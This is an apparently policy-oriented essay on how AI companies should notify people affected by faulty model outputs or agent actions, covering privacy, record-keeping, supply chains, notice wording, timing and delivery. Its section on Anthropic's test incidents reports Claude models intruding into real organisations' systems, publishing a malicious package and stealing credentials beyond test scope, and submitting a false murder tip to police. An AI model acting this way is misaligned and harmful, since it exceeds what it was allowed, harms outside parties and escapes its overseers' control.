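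One argument for scanning conversations to find affected users is that companies already scan them for misuse. It would be odd to accept automated scanning that helps a company enforce its rules but forbid scanning that could save a user from an overdose. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to all scanning, but it is less convincing to a user who agreed to a search for attackers and never imagined that the company would compile a list of people thinking of leaving their husbands.

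Technical controls can reduce the intrusion. Anthropic promises in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that by default none of its staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see them only under controlled conditions, such as when automated systems flag possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI has been testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). To notify people, a company could similarly have a program read the conversations and pass on only the accounts to contact. Staff would not see what anyone had asked, though the list of accounts would still be sensitive.

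Someone also has to measure the classifier's error rates, which normally means reading some conversations. Distinguishing a 1% false alarm rate from a 0.1% rate might take 3,000 unaffected conversations, which would produce about 30 false alarms at the first rate and three at the second. The company could ask for volunteers or use chats people sent in as feedback, which Anthropic keeps for five years. But people who send feedback are more likely than others to have had a problem, so those chats would give a biased estimate.

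There are also ways to reach people without searching what they wrote:

- **A note on the conversation.** The company can label every chat that the faulty model answered, using only dates and version numbers. People who never reopen the chat won't see it.
- **A self-check tool.** Users ask the company to search their own history, so they consent to it first. Facebook offered something similar to people who might have followed Russian propaganda accounts. Such a tool helps only those who have already heard about the problem and are worried enough to look.
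- **A message to everyone in the window.** This needs only a list of accounts and dates, and for a common and dangerous fault it may do more good than a search anyway.

The privacy objection therefore matters most for rare faults that have no easily detected sign, which are also the faults where searching the text would help most. An automated search, with no employee reading the text, seems justified for a physical danger such as a wrong dose, but a label and a self-check tool are enough for flattery about a business plan.

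### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete records of the inputs and outputs of a model and the software around it. Each record should include a timestamp, an anonymised user and session identifier, location data, and an identifier for the model or component. They also recommend logging the changes in every new version, including changes to training data, training methods and the surrounding software. Companies would keep the activity records for a fixed initial period, and for longer if they needed them for an investigation. They could also keep records for longer where an incident is more likely or could be more severe, such as when an AI agent helps people make financial decisions.

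The proposal is meant to help investigators find the cause of an incident, so it needs a few additions for notification. The Claude Code episode suggests recording which experiments and default settings applied to each session and which version of the program the user had installed. The company also can't use an anonymised identifier to find a user unless it keeps a key that links the identifier to an account. That key should be stored in a separate system, where few people can use it.

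Companies could ease much of the conflict between privacy and notification by keeping a brief index for longer than the conversations themselves. For each answer, the index would record the time, the account, the versions of the model and system prompt, and identifiers for any reference documents the model used, but none of the text. If a company deleted the text after 30 days and the index after a year, and discovered in August that a version used in January was faulty, it could still list everyone who had used that version. It could warn all of them, though it could not tell which of them had received a double dose.

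The audit logs for OpenAI's API, which OpenAI keeps even for customers with zero retention, are a partial precedent. They record administrative events, such as changes to users and access keys, and contain no requests or answers. An index of answers would reveal more, because it would show when a person used the chatbot and perhaps that the chatbot had consulted a page about HIV. Keeping one would also be voluntary in most cases. Ezell and colleagues warn that, without regulation, this kind of record-keeping depends on companies choosing to do it, and that uncertainty about liability can discourage them.

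## Settling who tells whom, including people who never used the model

Suppose the model with the painkiller fault also answers questions in a pharmacy chain's app. The developer knows the faulty version ran for nine days, but it may know little about the app beyond the pharmacy's billing details and a month of requests without customers' names. The pharmacy knows who its customers are but has no reason to think the answers were wrong. Neither company can send a useful warning without the other's help, and only the customer knows whether they took the double dose.

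Many chains are longer. The pharmacy may have bought its app from a software firm that reaches the model through a cloud company such as Amazon, in which case the developer may never have heard of the pharmacy. News can get lost at each stage. If the cloud company, the software firm and the pharmacy each pass a notice on to 80% of those they should, the share of affected customers who hear about the fault is

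*0.8³ ≈ 0.51*

or about half.

A fault can also start with the deployer, for instance when someone tampers with guidance that the pharmacy wrote for its assistant. The pharmacy can then warn its customers without help. If a weakness in the model let the attack succeed, the pharmacy should still tell the developer, because other deployers may be exposed to the same attack.

### Three ways of passing news down a chain

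Under the GDPR, the controller decides whether to notify the people affected by a data breach. The processor only has to tell the controller and, according to the European data protection authorities' guidelines, doesn't have to assess the risk first. This division of duties suits a model sold through an API, because the developer can't see how much harm a fault could do in each customer's product. For example, a fault that makes a model confuse milligrams with millilitres is dangerous for a pharmacy, even though it is trivial for a games studio.

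But small declines in a model's performance are too common for a developer to report every one, as a processor can with data breaches. A sensible threshold is to report any fault that could cause serious harm in at least one customer's product, even if most customers would never notice it.

In a product recall, by contrast, each business in the chain passes the message on to its own customers, so the manufacturer doesn't have to know who is at the end. This would help a developer that sells through a cloud company. But every business along the way can fail to pass the message on, as in the calculation above.

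Under a third arrangement, the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug in most US states meets its duty to warn patients by giving the doctor an adequate warning. Courts justify the rule on the grounds that the doctor understands the drug, knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe it. They have made exceptions where those reasons are weak. The highest court in Massachusetts made one in 1985 for birth control pills, partly because women taking them might see a doctor only once a year. New Jersey's highest court made another in 1999 for drugs that companies advertise directly to consumers.

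The rule fits a hospital where a doctor reads the model's suggestion before acting on it. It doesn't fit the pharmacy's app, because the pharmacy is an intermediary only for the payments, and no pharmacist reads an answer before the customer does.

A more useful rule comes from *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case in which the California Supreme Court let a supplier of dangerous materials leave it to the buyer to warn users. To do so, the supplier must have warned the buyer, or the buyer must already know of the danger, and the supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. Whether reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to warn people, and how practical it would be for the supplier to reach them itself. By this standard, a developer could leave notification to a hospital with a patient-safety office,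 but not to a two-person companion-app company that has ignored the developer's last three emails. The rule concerns products, so a court might not apply it to a model, but a developer should still consider the particular customer, as the rule requires.

### What developers promise their business customers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms for business customers both made the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suited its purpose. That is reasonable for ordinary errors, since a pharmacy, for example, knows better than the developer how much harm a wrong answer could do. It is much less reasonable for a fault that appears suddenly while the model is in use. A pharmacy that tested the model carefully in March can't be expected to discover on its own that an update in June doubled the doses the model gives.

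Developers promise in their data-processing terms to tell business customers about personal data breaches, because the GDPR requires it. Anthropic has also promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model they are actively using. Neither promise covers a fault that only makes answers worse. But a company that can identify and contact the customers using a model it is about to retire can do the same when a model is faulty.

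European law goes a little further. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date so that businesses building on their models understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A known fault is arguably a limitation, but the article sets no deadline for announcing one. Documentation of the current model also doesn't help a business whose customers got bad answers from the previous version.

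### A proposal to notify customers in tiers

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was an early statement of how an AI developer should tell its customers about problems. A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model already in use, from blocking certain users to shutting the model down. The framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring, carrying out the correction (which includes notifying customers), and recovery.

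In their worked example, an invented company raises the hourly limit on requests to its model. People then use the model to run agents that try to destabilise a small country's government and to uncover American chip makers' trade secrets. The company responds as follows:

1. It restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.
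2. It alerts customers by email and through the API portal.
3. It contacts the remaining safety-critical customers individually to discuss switching to other systems.
4. It informs government agencies and industry partners.

Customers learn from these notices that the model will handle fewer requests, not that its earlier answers were unsafe, because O'Brien and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes such as several million deaths. The tiers are easy to adapt to output faults, though. The developer would rank customers by the harm that past answers may already have done, then telephone the pharmacy, email a tax adviser and leave a message in the portal for the games studio.

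To do this, the developer has to know beforehand what its customers use the model for. The invented company had a list of approved safety-critical customers, and a real developer could ask about high-stakes uses when a business opens an account.

O'Brien and colleagues also recommend that developers use contracts to establish with customers that they may make such corrections. A contract could deal with output faults in the same way:

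- The customer names a person to receive safety notices, and the developer supplies the version, the dates, the signs of the fault and some questions that trigger it.
- The customer searches its own records, tells the people affected within an agreed time and reports how many it reached.
- If the customer fails to do so, the developer may publish a notice that names the customer's product.
- Customers who resell the model put the same terms in their own contracts.

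The third term follows the auditors' practice of going over a client's head when the client won't correct its accounts. Deployers would dislike it, and a developer might hesitate to insist on it while a competitor offers the same service without it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies that put safety first may fall behind those that don't, and they want developers, regulators and standards bodies to agree on a common approach to corrections. A common rule on notices would also reduce this competitive pressure, since no developer would lose customers by being the first to adopt it.

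### Models that anyone can download

The framework leaves out models that anyone can download, because a developer can't enforce restrictions on copies it doesn't control. The developer can still issue warnings without that control, but the people to warn are hard to find because it has no customer list. People may also have retrained the model and republished it under another name, with the fault still in it.

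Developers of open models sometimes have a partial list of users. Meta, for example, has required people to give their contact details before downloading its Llama models. Many businesses pay a hosting company to run an open model for them, and that company knows who they are. The developer can ask the large hosts to pass on a notice, much as a manufacturer asks its distributors to.

Software developers have a better system for the rest. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, can automatically alert the owner of a project that uses a component with a known security flaw, so the owner doesn't have to follow the news or remember using the component. A similar service for models would need a public register of faulty versions, and apps would have to record exactly which version they contain. The service would reach the people who build apps, but they would still have to tell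 their users.

The EU AI Act leaves this gap open because it exempts openly licensed models from the documentation duty in Article 53 unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

### Anthropic's intrusions into outside systems

An AI agent can harm people who have no connection with the model, its developer or any of its customers. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a series of such cases from its own tests. The most serious happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected, and it broke into real organisations.

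The table gives the dates that Anthropic, the Philadelphia police and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have made public.

| What happened | When | Who found it, and when | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic notified its testing partner and the organisations on 27 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January 2026 | Anthropic, August | Anthropic had notified all affected parties by 9 September |
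| Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of AISI's tests | Before August 2026 | AISI | AISI published a report on 4 August |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, 28 September | Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October |
| Claude took unintended actions on other government websites | Not given | Anthropic | Anthropic had notified each agency and briefed the White House by 9 October |

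Anthropic was quick to send notices once it knew about the three intrusions. It identified them on a Friday in July and sent the notices the following Monday, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, which strongly supports the argument that a company should tell people about a danger they can't discover themselves. Three days later, Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. It had no business relationship with these organisations, and a stranger's message saying that an AI has broken into your computers looks a lot like a scam.

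Notifying an organisation doesn't always inform everyone affected. At one company, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic could tell the company, but would have had no good reason to search the stolen data for the names and addresses of the people in it. The company knew who they were, and if the data was personal, breach law would normally make the company responsible for telling them. Anthropic doesn't mention in its July post whether anyone told them.

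In another of these intrusions, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In roughly an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then stole and used. Anthropic notified PyPI and the three organisations, but its July post mentions no notices to the owners of the other 14 systems. In September, Anthropic said it had notified "all affected parties". That may include these owners, depending on whether Anthropic counts people who ran the package without obvious harm as affected. The owners had good reason to want to know, because checking a machine for malware takes little time and malware left in place can do serious damage.

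Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. Because AISI ran the tests, it had the chance to identify those affected before the developer did, so it was the natural body to contact them. The same reasoning applies to a business whose agent sends a false complaint to a regulator. The business gave the agent its task and has the record of the agent's actions, so it should write to the regulator. The developer should join in if it finds the same behaviour among several customers.

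### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The case in Philadelphia did much less damage but led to the sharpest public criticism. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July it reached a police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the site's form and claimed to remember someone "matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields empty.

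The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the police's account of what followed. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, shut down the automated test and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic and the police met the next day. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip "unacceptable".

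Of the 81-day delay, 72 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. To shorten that part, the company needs better monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by the end of August it had deployed a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access, and alerts a human. But this test involved real websites by design, so an alarm for unexpected access might well not have gone off.

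The other nine days are harder to excuse. Anthropic may have wanted to check for similar cases first. The tip turned out to be harmless because the police had filtered it out, but the company could not have known that on 28 September. For all it knew, a detective was working from the tip that week. A short message asking the police to disregard the tip would have removed the danger, and the explanation could have followed.

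If a detective had questioned a man because he matched the description, that man would have been the person most affected, and Anthropic would have had no way of knowing he existed. Only the police could have told him why they were questioning him, so they would have been in the same position as the prosecutors in the FBI hair cases.

Anthropic says it left the organisations unnamed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are fair reasons to keep names out of a public report when each organisation has already been told privately, but members of the public can't tell whether an agency that holds their records was among them.

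These cases suggest that people harmed by an agent's actions are often easier to find than people harmed by a chatbot's words. When an agent submits a form or sends an email, the record of its work normally includes the address. For example, Anthropic didn't need a classifier to identify which police department to call.

### People in fake images, false claims and wrong scores

In early 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexualised images. It is unclear whether xAI ever told the people in the pictures. Many found out for themselves, because users posted their requests publicly on X, underneath the photographs they wanted altered. If a stranger had instead uploaded a photograph in a private conversation, the person in it would not have found out this way.

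xAI could have sent notices fairly easily for the public requests, because the same company owned Grok and X and could see which account had posted the original photograph. The account's owner wasn't always the person in the picture, but would often have known who was. For private uploads, the company would probably have needed face recognition to identify people. Running it on millions of strangers to tell a few of them about a privacy violation would also have been a serious intrusion.

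A notice could also have helped people get images taken down, because they can't ask a platform to remove an image they don't know about. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required social media platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. But the law doesn't cover every humiliating image, and one in which Grok had put a woman in a bikini might not qualify.

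Some victims may prefer not to know, especially if the image never left a private chat and the company has deleted it, so the decision to notify should depend on the circumstances. If the image was public or the user downloaded it, it may resurface at any time, and the victim's interest in being ready for that seems stronger than the wish to protect her from distress.

False statements about people call for two separate messages. If a fault makes a model mix up people with similar names and accuse some of them of crimes, the company should first send a correction to the users who read the accusations. Article 19 of the GDPR may require this anyway if the accused person asks for a correction. The company should also tell the accused person if it can identify them with confidence, since a letter to the wrong person would start another rumour. It often can't do so when the name is common.

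When a model has given people wrong scores, the deployer is nearly always the one who should notify them. Suppose a developer learns that its model for screening job applications, used by 300 employers, has been marking down people with a gap in their employment. The developer may never have seen an applicant's name, but each employer has the applications and can run them through the repaired model. The employer should then contact the applicants whose results change. It might prefer to keep quiet, because a rejected applicant who learns of the fault may sue. The developer should therefore ask each employer how many applicants it has contacted, and publish the dates of the fault so that applicants can ask about their own applications.

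US credit law has a small but useful precedent. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied it. If employers had to name the model they used in rejecting an applicant, the people it had harmed could recognize that a later public notice about that model concerned them.

### When the danger comes from the user

AI companies also face the question of whether to warn strangers whom a user threatens, which is separate from notifying people about a model's fault. In 1969 a student, Prosenjit Poddar, killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his therapist at a University of California hospital that he intended to. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable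 care to protect the potential victim. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 more that permit therapists to disclose threats.

Lior argues for a narrow version of this duty for AI companies. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended a British Columbia user's account over disturbing conversations but did not alert the police, because it saw no evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The following February, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in which nine people died, including the shooter.

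In that account, the question of whether to call the police would have been the same even if ChatGPT's answers had contained no faults. The duty in *Tarasoff* arises from what the user may do and is owed to the possible victim, or to the police on the victim's behalf. Notice of an output fault is owed because of what the model did, even to a user who poses no danger to anyone.

The objections differ too. Lior acknowledges that even trained therapists predict violence badly, that a company with millions of users would raise many false alarms, and that there is often no named victim to warn. A broad duty could also lead companies to stop monitoring, so that they never learn of a threat. Only this last objection applies strongly to a fault such as the double dose. The company doesn't have to predict anyone's behaviour to know that the dose was wrong.

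Both duties apply when a model's answers help make a user dangerous. Lior discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit filed in March 2026 by a father who alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself so that he and the chatbot could "be together". According to the complaint, the son's account had set off 38 flags for sensitive content in five weeks, and Google never restricted it. If these allegations are true, Google had grounds to protect him both because he was in danger and because its own model was adding to that danger. The second reason is harder to dismiss, since a company can't plausibly call itself a bystander to its own chatbot's advice.

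In such cases, the usual notice may be the wrong first step. Suppose a model, after a sycophantic update, has been agreeing with a man who believes his mother is poisoning him. An email telling him that some recent answers were unreliable might convince him that she had influenced the company too. If his messages also suggest that he may hurt her, the company should contact emergency services before it writes to him.

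A company that searches its records for people affected by sycophancy should expect to find conversations like this one. Some people on the resulting mailing list will be in danger or dangerous to someone else, so before the search begins, the company needs trained staff ready to assess those cases.

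## Writing, timing and delivering the notice

People who receive a notice about a faulty model need to know which of the answers they were given it concerns, the dates of those answers, what was wrong with them, and how sure the company is. They also need a reminder of what they may have done because of those answers, instructions for what to do now, and someone to contact with questions. The email that the FTC wrote for customers of Workado, the maker of the AI-text detector, is short and clear but leaves out most of this. The table compares it with the notice that EU law requires for a dangerous consumer product.

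| What the reader needs | Workado's email | EU recall notice |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs or items | The detector's name, but no dates | Name, picture, batch or serial number, and where and when it was sold |
| What was wrong | Workado had no proof of 98% accuracy | A clear description of the hazard |
| How sure the sender is | "The FTC says"; no estimate of the true accuracy | No words that play down the risk |
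| What the reader may have done | Nothing | A request to tell others, if appropriate |
| What to do now | Nothing, beyond a hope that customers will use the tool | Stop using the product; choose a remedy |
| Whom to contact | A web address and the sender's details | A free phone number or interactive online service |

### What Workado's customers did not learn

The Federal Trade Commission attached the wording of Workado's notice to its order. In about 130 words, Workado tells customers that it has settled charges of making false or unsubstantiated claims and has stopped advertising 98% accuracy. It also says it hopes they will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing".

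The email leaves out the 53% accuracy figure in the FTC's complaint. That figure matters to anyone who used the tool to judge other people's work. Suppose that an editor ran freelance articles through it, that a fifth of them were AI-written, and that the tool was equally accurate on human and AI text. If it had been 98% accurate, the share of flagged articles that really were AI-written would have been

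*0.2 × 0.98 / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.92*

At 53% accuracy, the same calculation gives 0.22, so nearly four in five of the writers she suspected had done nothing wrong. An editor who learns only that Workado lacked proof for its 98% accuracy claim might guess that the true figure was about 90% and not revisit her old decisions.

Two more sentences would have fixed this: "In tests cited by the FTC, our detector was right about 53% of the time on general text. If you used it to decide that someone had passed off AI writing as their own, please look at that decision again." Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but the email already attributes the complaint about proof to the FTC and could have done the same with the test result.

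The FTC required Workado to send the email from an authorised company address, with full contact details and a signature that included its former name, Content at Scale. Customers who had signed up under that name might otherwise have deleted the email because they didn't recognise the sender.

### Words that play down a danger

Article 36 of the European Union's product safety regulation, the GPSR, requires the headline "Product safety recall" and bans wording that could make the hazard seem smaller. Its examples include "voluntary", "precautionary", "in rare situations" and any statement that there have been no reported accidents. The template in the European Commission's *Product Safety Recall* repeats the ban and makes an apology optional.

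Such wording had been common. The European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to improve the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) examined 55 recall campaigns and found that 35 used terms that could play down the risk. "Voluntary" or "precautionary" appeared in 27, and "in rare cases" or similar in 20. In focus groups about notices for a faulty coffee machine, a Portuguese participant said they would probably make another coffee or two before returning the machine if the notice mentioned only overheating, but would never switch it on again after reading a warning about electric shock. Focus groups are better evidence of how people understand a word than of what they would do at home, but this response still suggests that the choice of words matters.

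OpenAI's description of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o as "overly flattering or agreeable", like "overheating", names the malfunction but not the danger. For a user who had discussed giving up medication, the equivalent of "electric shock" would have been "ChatGPT sometimes encouraged people to stop taking medicines they needed".

An AI company can't adopt the ban on the phrase "in rare situations" as easily. Every kettle in a faulty batch may have the same bad switch, but most people who used a faulty model probably got sound answers, and a notice that implied otherwise would be misleading. The company can state the certain facts without qualification (the dates, the fault and this person's use of the model) and give the frequency as a number. The number should come after the instructions because, according to the European Commission study, people can misunderstand a danger expressed as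 a probability.

### What researchers found in breach letters

Companies have written far more letters about stolen data than about bad advice, and researchers have found many problems with the data-breach letters. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analysed 161 notices that companies sent to US consumers in the first half of 2018, taken at random from a public database in Maryland. On a standard readability scale, 97% were difficult or fairly difficult to read. The median notice had 1,575 words, took over six minutes to read and recommended eight actions. A credit freeze, which stops thieves from opening accounts in the victim's name, is one of the most effective actions, but 73% of the notices listed it only in an appendix. Only 64% gave the date of the breach, without which readers can't tell how long they have been at risk.

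The researchers also found hedges such as "may" and "potentially" in 70% of the notices, where they obscured whether the breach had affected the reader. In 40%, the company said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data. That may well have been true, but it doesn't rule out misuse. The study did not measure how recipients behaved, so the link between bad notices and inaction is the researchers' hypothesis.

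Companies may write less clearly about more serious data breaches. *An investigation of the impact of data breach severity on the readability* (2019) covers 512 breaches at 281 US firms from 2012 to 2015. Letters about more severe breaches were longer and harder to read, and they contained fewer numbers. The researchers infer that managers may have been obscuring bad news. Serious breaches take more explaining, which could account for the length, but they should also give companies more figures to report.

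Letters have not become more informative since. Government Technology's *2025 Data Breach Report* reports that 70% of breach notices in 2025 did not explain how the breach had happened, although 75% of victims wanted a general explanation and a plain list of the data exposed. In the first half of 2026, only 24% gave details of the method of attack, the lowest share on record, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026). Hedged wording is also still in use. *Sample Notification Letter*, a 2025 letter on the Massachusetts government's website, tells people about an incident that "may have affected" their information on a server that someone "may" have entered.

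In a notice about bad advice, a list of the reader's own conversations takes the place of the list of exposed data in a data breach notice. Most readers need only one sentence about the cause, such as a faulty update, with a link or a page in the app for anyone who wants the technical details.

### A model notice

Suppose that an update made an invented chatbot, Larkwell, miss some dangerous drug interactions for six days. The company has checked a sample of the answers but doesn't yet know exactly which ones were wrong. It could write:

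> **Subject: Safety notice about Larkwell's answers on medicines, 3–8 March**
>
> From 3 to 8 March, Larkwell told some people that medicines were safe to take together when the combination could seriously harm them. You asked Larkwell about medicines during those days.
>
> **What to do now**
>
> 1. If you feel seriously unwell after combining medicines on Larkwell's advice, call the emergency services and tell them what you took.
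> 2. If you are still taking medicines together on Larkwell's advice, call a pharmacist or doctor before your next dose. Don't stop a prescribed medicine without asking them.
> 3. If you passed an answer on to someone else, please send them this message too.
>
> **What we know**
>
> About 1 in 50 of these answers was wrong. We can't yet tell whether yours was, so please check even if it seemed sensible. The fault began with an update that we have removed. We are sorry.
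>
> **Finding your answers**
>
> Open Larkwell as you normally do and look for conversations marked "Safety notice". This email has no links, and we will never ask you for a password or payment. You can call us free on the number in the app. We will write again by 16 March.

The notice is about 200 words long, roughly an eighth of the median breach letter. The subject line begins with "Important" because an appliance maker told the European Commission's researchers that people seemed to open emails with that word or "Update" more often than some that began with the company's name. The notice gives dates so that people who didn't use Larkwell that week can stop reading. Neither the subject line nor the text names a drug, because a colleague who saw the notification on a locked phone could then learn that the phone's owner takes HIV medication.

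The opening sentence describes the danger in ordinary words. Few patients would recognise "incomplete interaction information", which a company lawyer might prefer, as a reason to call a pharmacist. The next sentence omits "may" because the company knows from its logs that this person asked about medicines.

The notice gives three instructions, with the most urgent first. Under Article 36, the company would normally tell people to stop using the product immediately, but suddenly stopping a prescribed drug can be as dangerous as the interaction. "Before your next dose" sets a deadline without that risk. The third instruction comes from the EU rule about sharing recall notices, and it matters because someone may have asked the model on behalf of an elderly parent whom the company cannot otherwise reach.

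The estimate of 1 in 50 shows how sure the company is, and the next sentence keeps readers from taking it as reassurance. The apology includes no excuse. The company promises another message on a fixed date, so it can send this one before finishing its investigation.

### When to send it

Delay is costly because people go on acting on the advice. Suppose that each day 5% of those who haven't yet acted on a wrong answer do so. The share who have acted after *d* days is

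*1 − 0.95ᵈ*

which comes to 5% after one day, 30% after a week and 51% after two weeks. The 5% is invented, and for a question about tonight's tablets it would be much higher. For those who have already acted, a notice may still limit the harm, but it can no longer prevent the first dose.

Companies have several reasons to wait, some much better than others.

| Reason for waiting | What the recipient loses | How long it justifies |
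|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't know the cause | Time in which to check the answer before acting on it | No time, once the company is reasonably sure the fault is real |
| It doesn't know everyone affected | The same, even for people it has already identified | No time for the people it has identified |
| Attackers can still use the weakness | The chance to distrust new answers as well as old ones | Usually hours, while engineers disable the feature |
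| The police ask for silence | The chance to protect their money or preserve evidence | A fixed period, if nobody is in physical danger |
| Lawyers want to revise the wording | All of the above | Hours, if the company has a draft ready |

The main objection to writing early is that the first message will be incomplete. In Security Boulevard's *Data Breach Notifications* (2019), a security specialist warns that companies often have to notify consumers before they know what the thieves took, which can lead to piecemeal notices and confusion. For example, PowerSchool, which sells software to schools, discovered a breach on 28 December 2024, but its initial investigation didn't reveal the full scope. It eventually sent more than 71.9 million notices, Government Technology reports.

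A company can avoid most of the confusion of staged notices by planning them as a series. The first gives the dates, the danger and the immediate precaution. In the second, the company explains what has changed and tells people whose answers turned out to be sound that they can stop worrying. A third may be necessary if the company finds more affected people. Each notice should begin with the new information, since a reader who sees the same opening paragraph again will assume it is the same email.

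When the risk is minor, it can be reasonable to wait for a list of the people affected before notifying anyone. The analytics firm Mixpanel detected a breach on 8 November 2025 and told OpenAI soon afterwards, but didn't hand over the stolen dataset until 25 November, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). During those 17 days, OpenAI's customers had no particular reason to distrust a convincing email that used their details. That is a tolerable risk when the leaked data is an email address. If the dataset had listed people taking a dangerous combination of drugs, OpenAI should have sent a general warning to all its API customers the day Mixpanel told it about the breach.

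While a weakness is still open, the company can usually warn users without revealing how the attack works. For example, it could write, "An outsider may have changed Larkwell's advice about investments since Monday." This tells users what they need to know and gives attackers very little help. The company can withhold the exact hidden instruction until the weakness is fixed, because others could copy it. If even a vague warning would help attackers, the company should switch off the affected feature first. It shouldn't leave people using a model it knows is compromised just because a warning would be awkward.

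Requests from the police to delay notice are harder to decide on, because the company can't easily judge how much an investigation needs secrecy. US health privacy law has a sensible rule for data breaches, which lets an organisation delay notice for as long as officials specify in writing, but for at most 30 days if the request is oral. An AI company could also require a written time limit, and refuse any delay that would leave people taking a dangerous dose. Even a purely financial case needs a short limit, because someone whose assistant has been steering them towards a fraudulent investment could lose more money every day the police watch the fraudster.

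Companies may also hesitate because they fear for their reputation. According to the European Commission's *EU guide on the Recall process from A to Z*, trust in a company can rise after a well-managed recall. This fits the experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it corrected its own mistake.

### How to deliver it

Of the 161 breach notices that Zou and colleagues studied, 154 went by post, largely because many laws required it. AI companies often have no postal address for their users, so they have three main options.

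Email reaches people who have stopped using the model, but it competes with advertising and may end up in the spam folder. A message inside the app is harder to fake and easier to notice, but only people who return to the app will see it. A note on the conversation appears next to the bad advice. If someone reopens the chat six months later to look up a dose, the note will still be there, while the email will be buried under newer ones. The note won't help someone who relies on a copy they wrote on paper. It could read, "This answer came from a faulty version of Larkwell. Ask a pharmacist before relying on it."

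For a physical danger, the company should use all three on the same day.

Fraudsters can also imitate any genuine notice. In a survey by the Identity Theft Resource Center, 54% of consumers reported more targeted phishing attempts after a breach. News that a model had given faulty medical advice would be just as useful to fraudsters as news of a breach, because a frightened person may well click on a link that says "check whether your medicines are safe".

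The best defence is to let recipients confirm the notice without having to trust it. The model notice has no links and sends people to the app they already use, where they will find the same message. The company can also publish the full wording on its website, so suspicious recipients can compare the two. This takes some readers a little more effort, and a few who would have clicked on a link will give up. That seems an acceptable tradeoff, because a company that sends links in safety emails teaches its users to trust scammers who do the same.

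Alarming design can make people distrust a notice. Some people in the European focus groups liked a red frame around a recall notice, but others said it looked like spam in an email. Several thought it would work better on a poster in a shop.

Companies sometimes have to correct a notice after publishing it. In its first public post about the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI described the affected group as API users. On 19 December it added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, such as some who had contacted its help centre, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). OpenAI said it had notified all of these users at the same time as the API users. But for the three weeks before the update, a ChatGPT user who checked the public post could have concluded that the genuine notification email was fake.

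### How Twitter and Facebook told people about Russian propaganda

The two largest attempts to tell people that someone had manipulated what they read online came after the 2016 US election. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation linked to the government, had run fake accounts and pages on several social networks. Fortune (2017) reports that members of Congress pressed Facebook to identify and inform the people who had seen the agency's posts.

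On 19 January 2018, Twitter announced that it would email 677,775 people in the United States who had followed a Kremlin-linked troll account, or had retweeted or liked its posts, during the election period (CNN, *Twitter to tell 677,775 people they interacted with Kremlin-linked trolls*, 2018). By 31 January the number had risen to about 1.4 million, according to Twitter (2018). BuzzFeed News reports that the larger figure included people who had quoted, replied to or mentioned the accounts, and people who had opted out of most of Twitter's emails. Opting out of marketing emails doesn't mean opting out of safety warnings, so an AI company should set up a separate channel for those warnings in advance.

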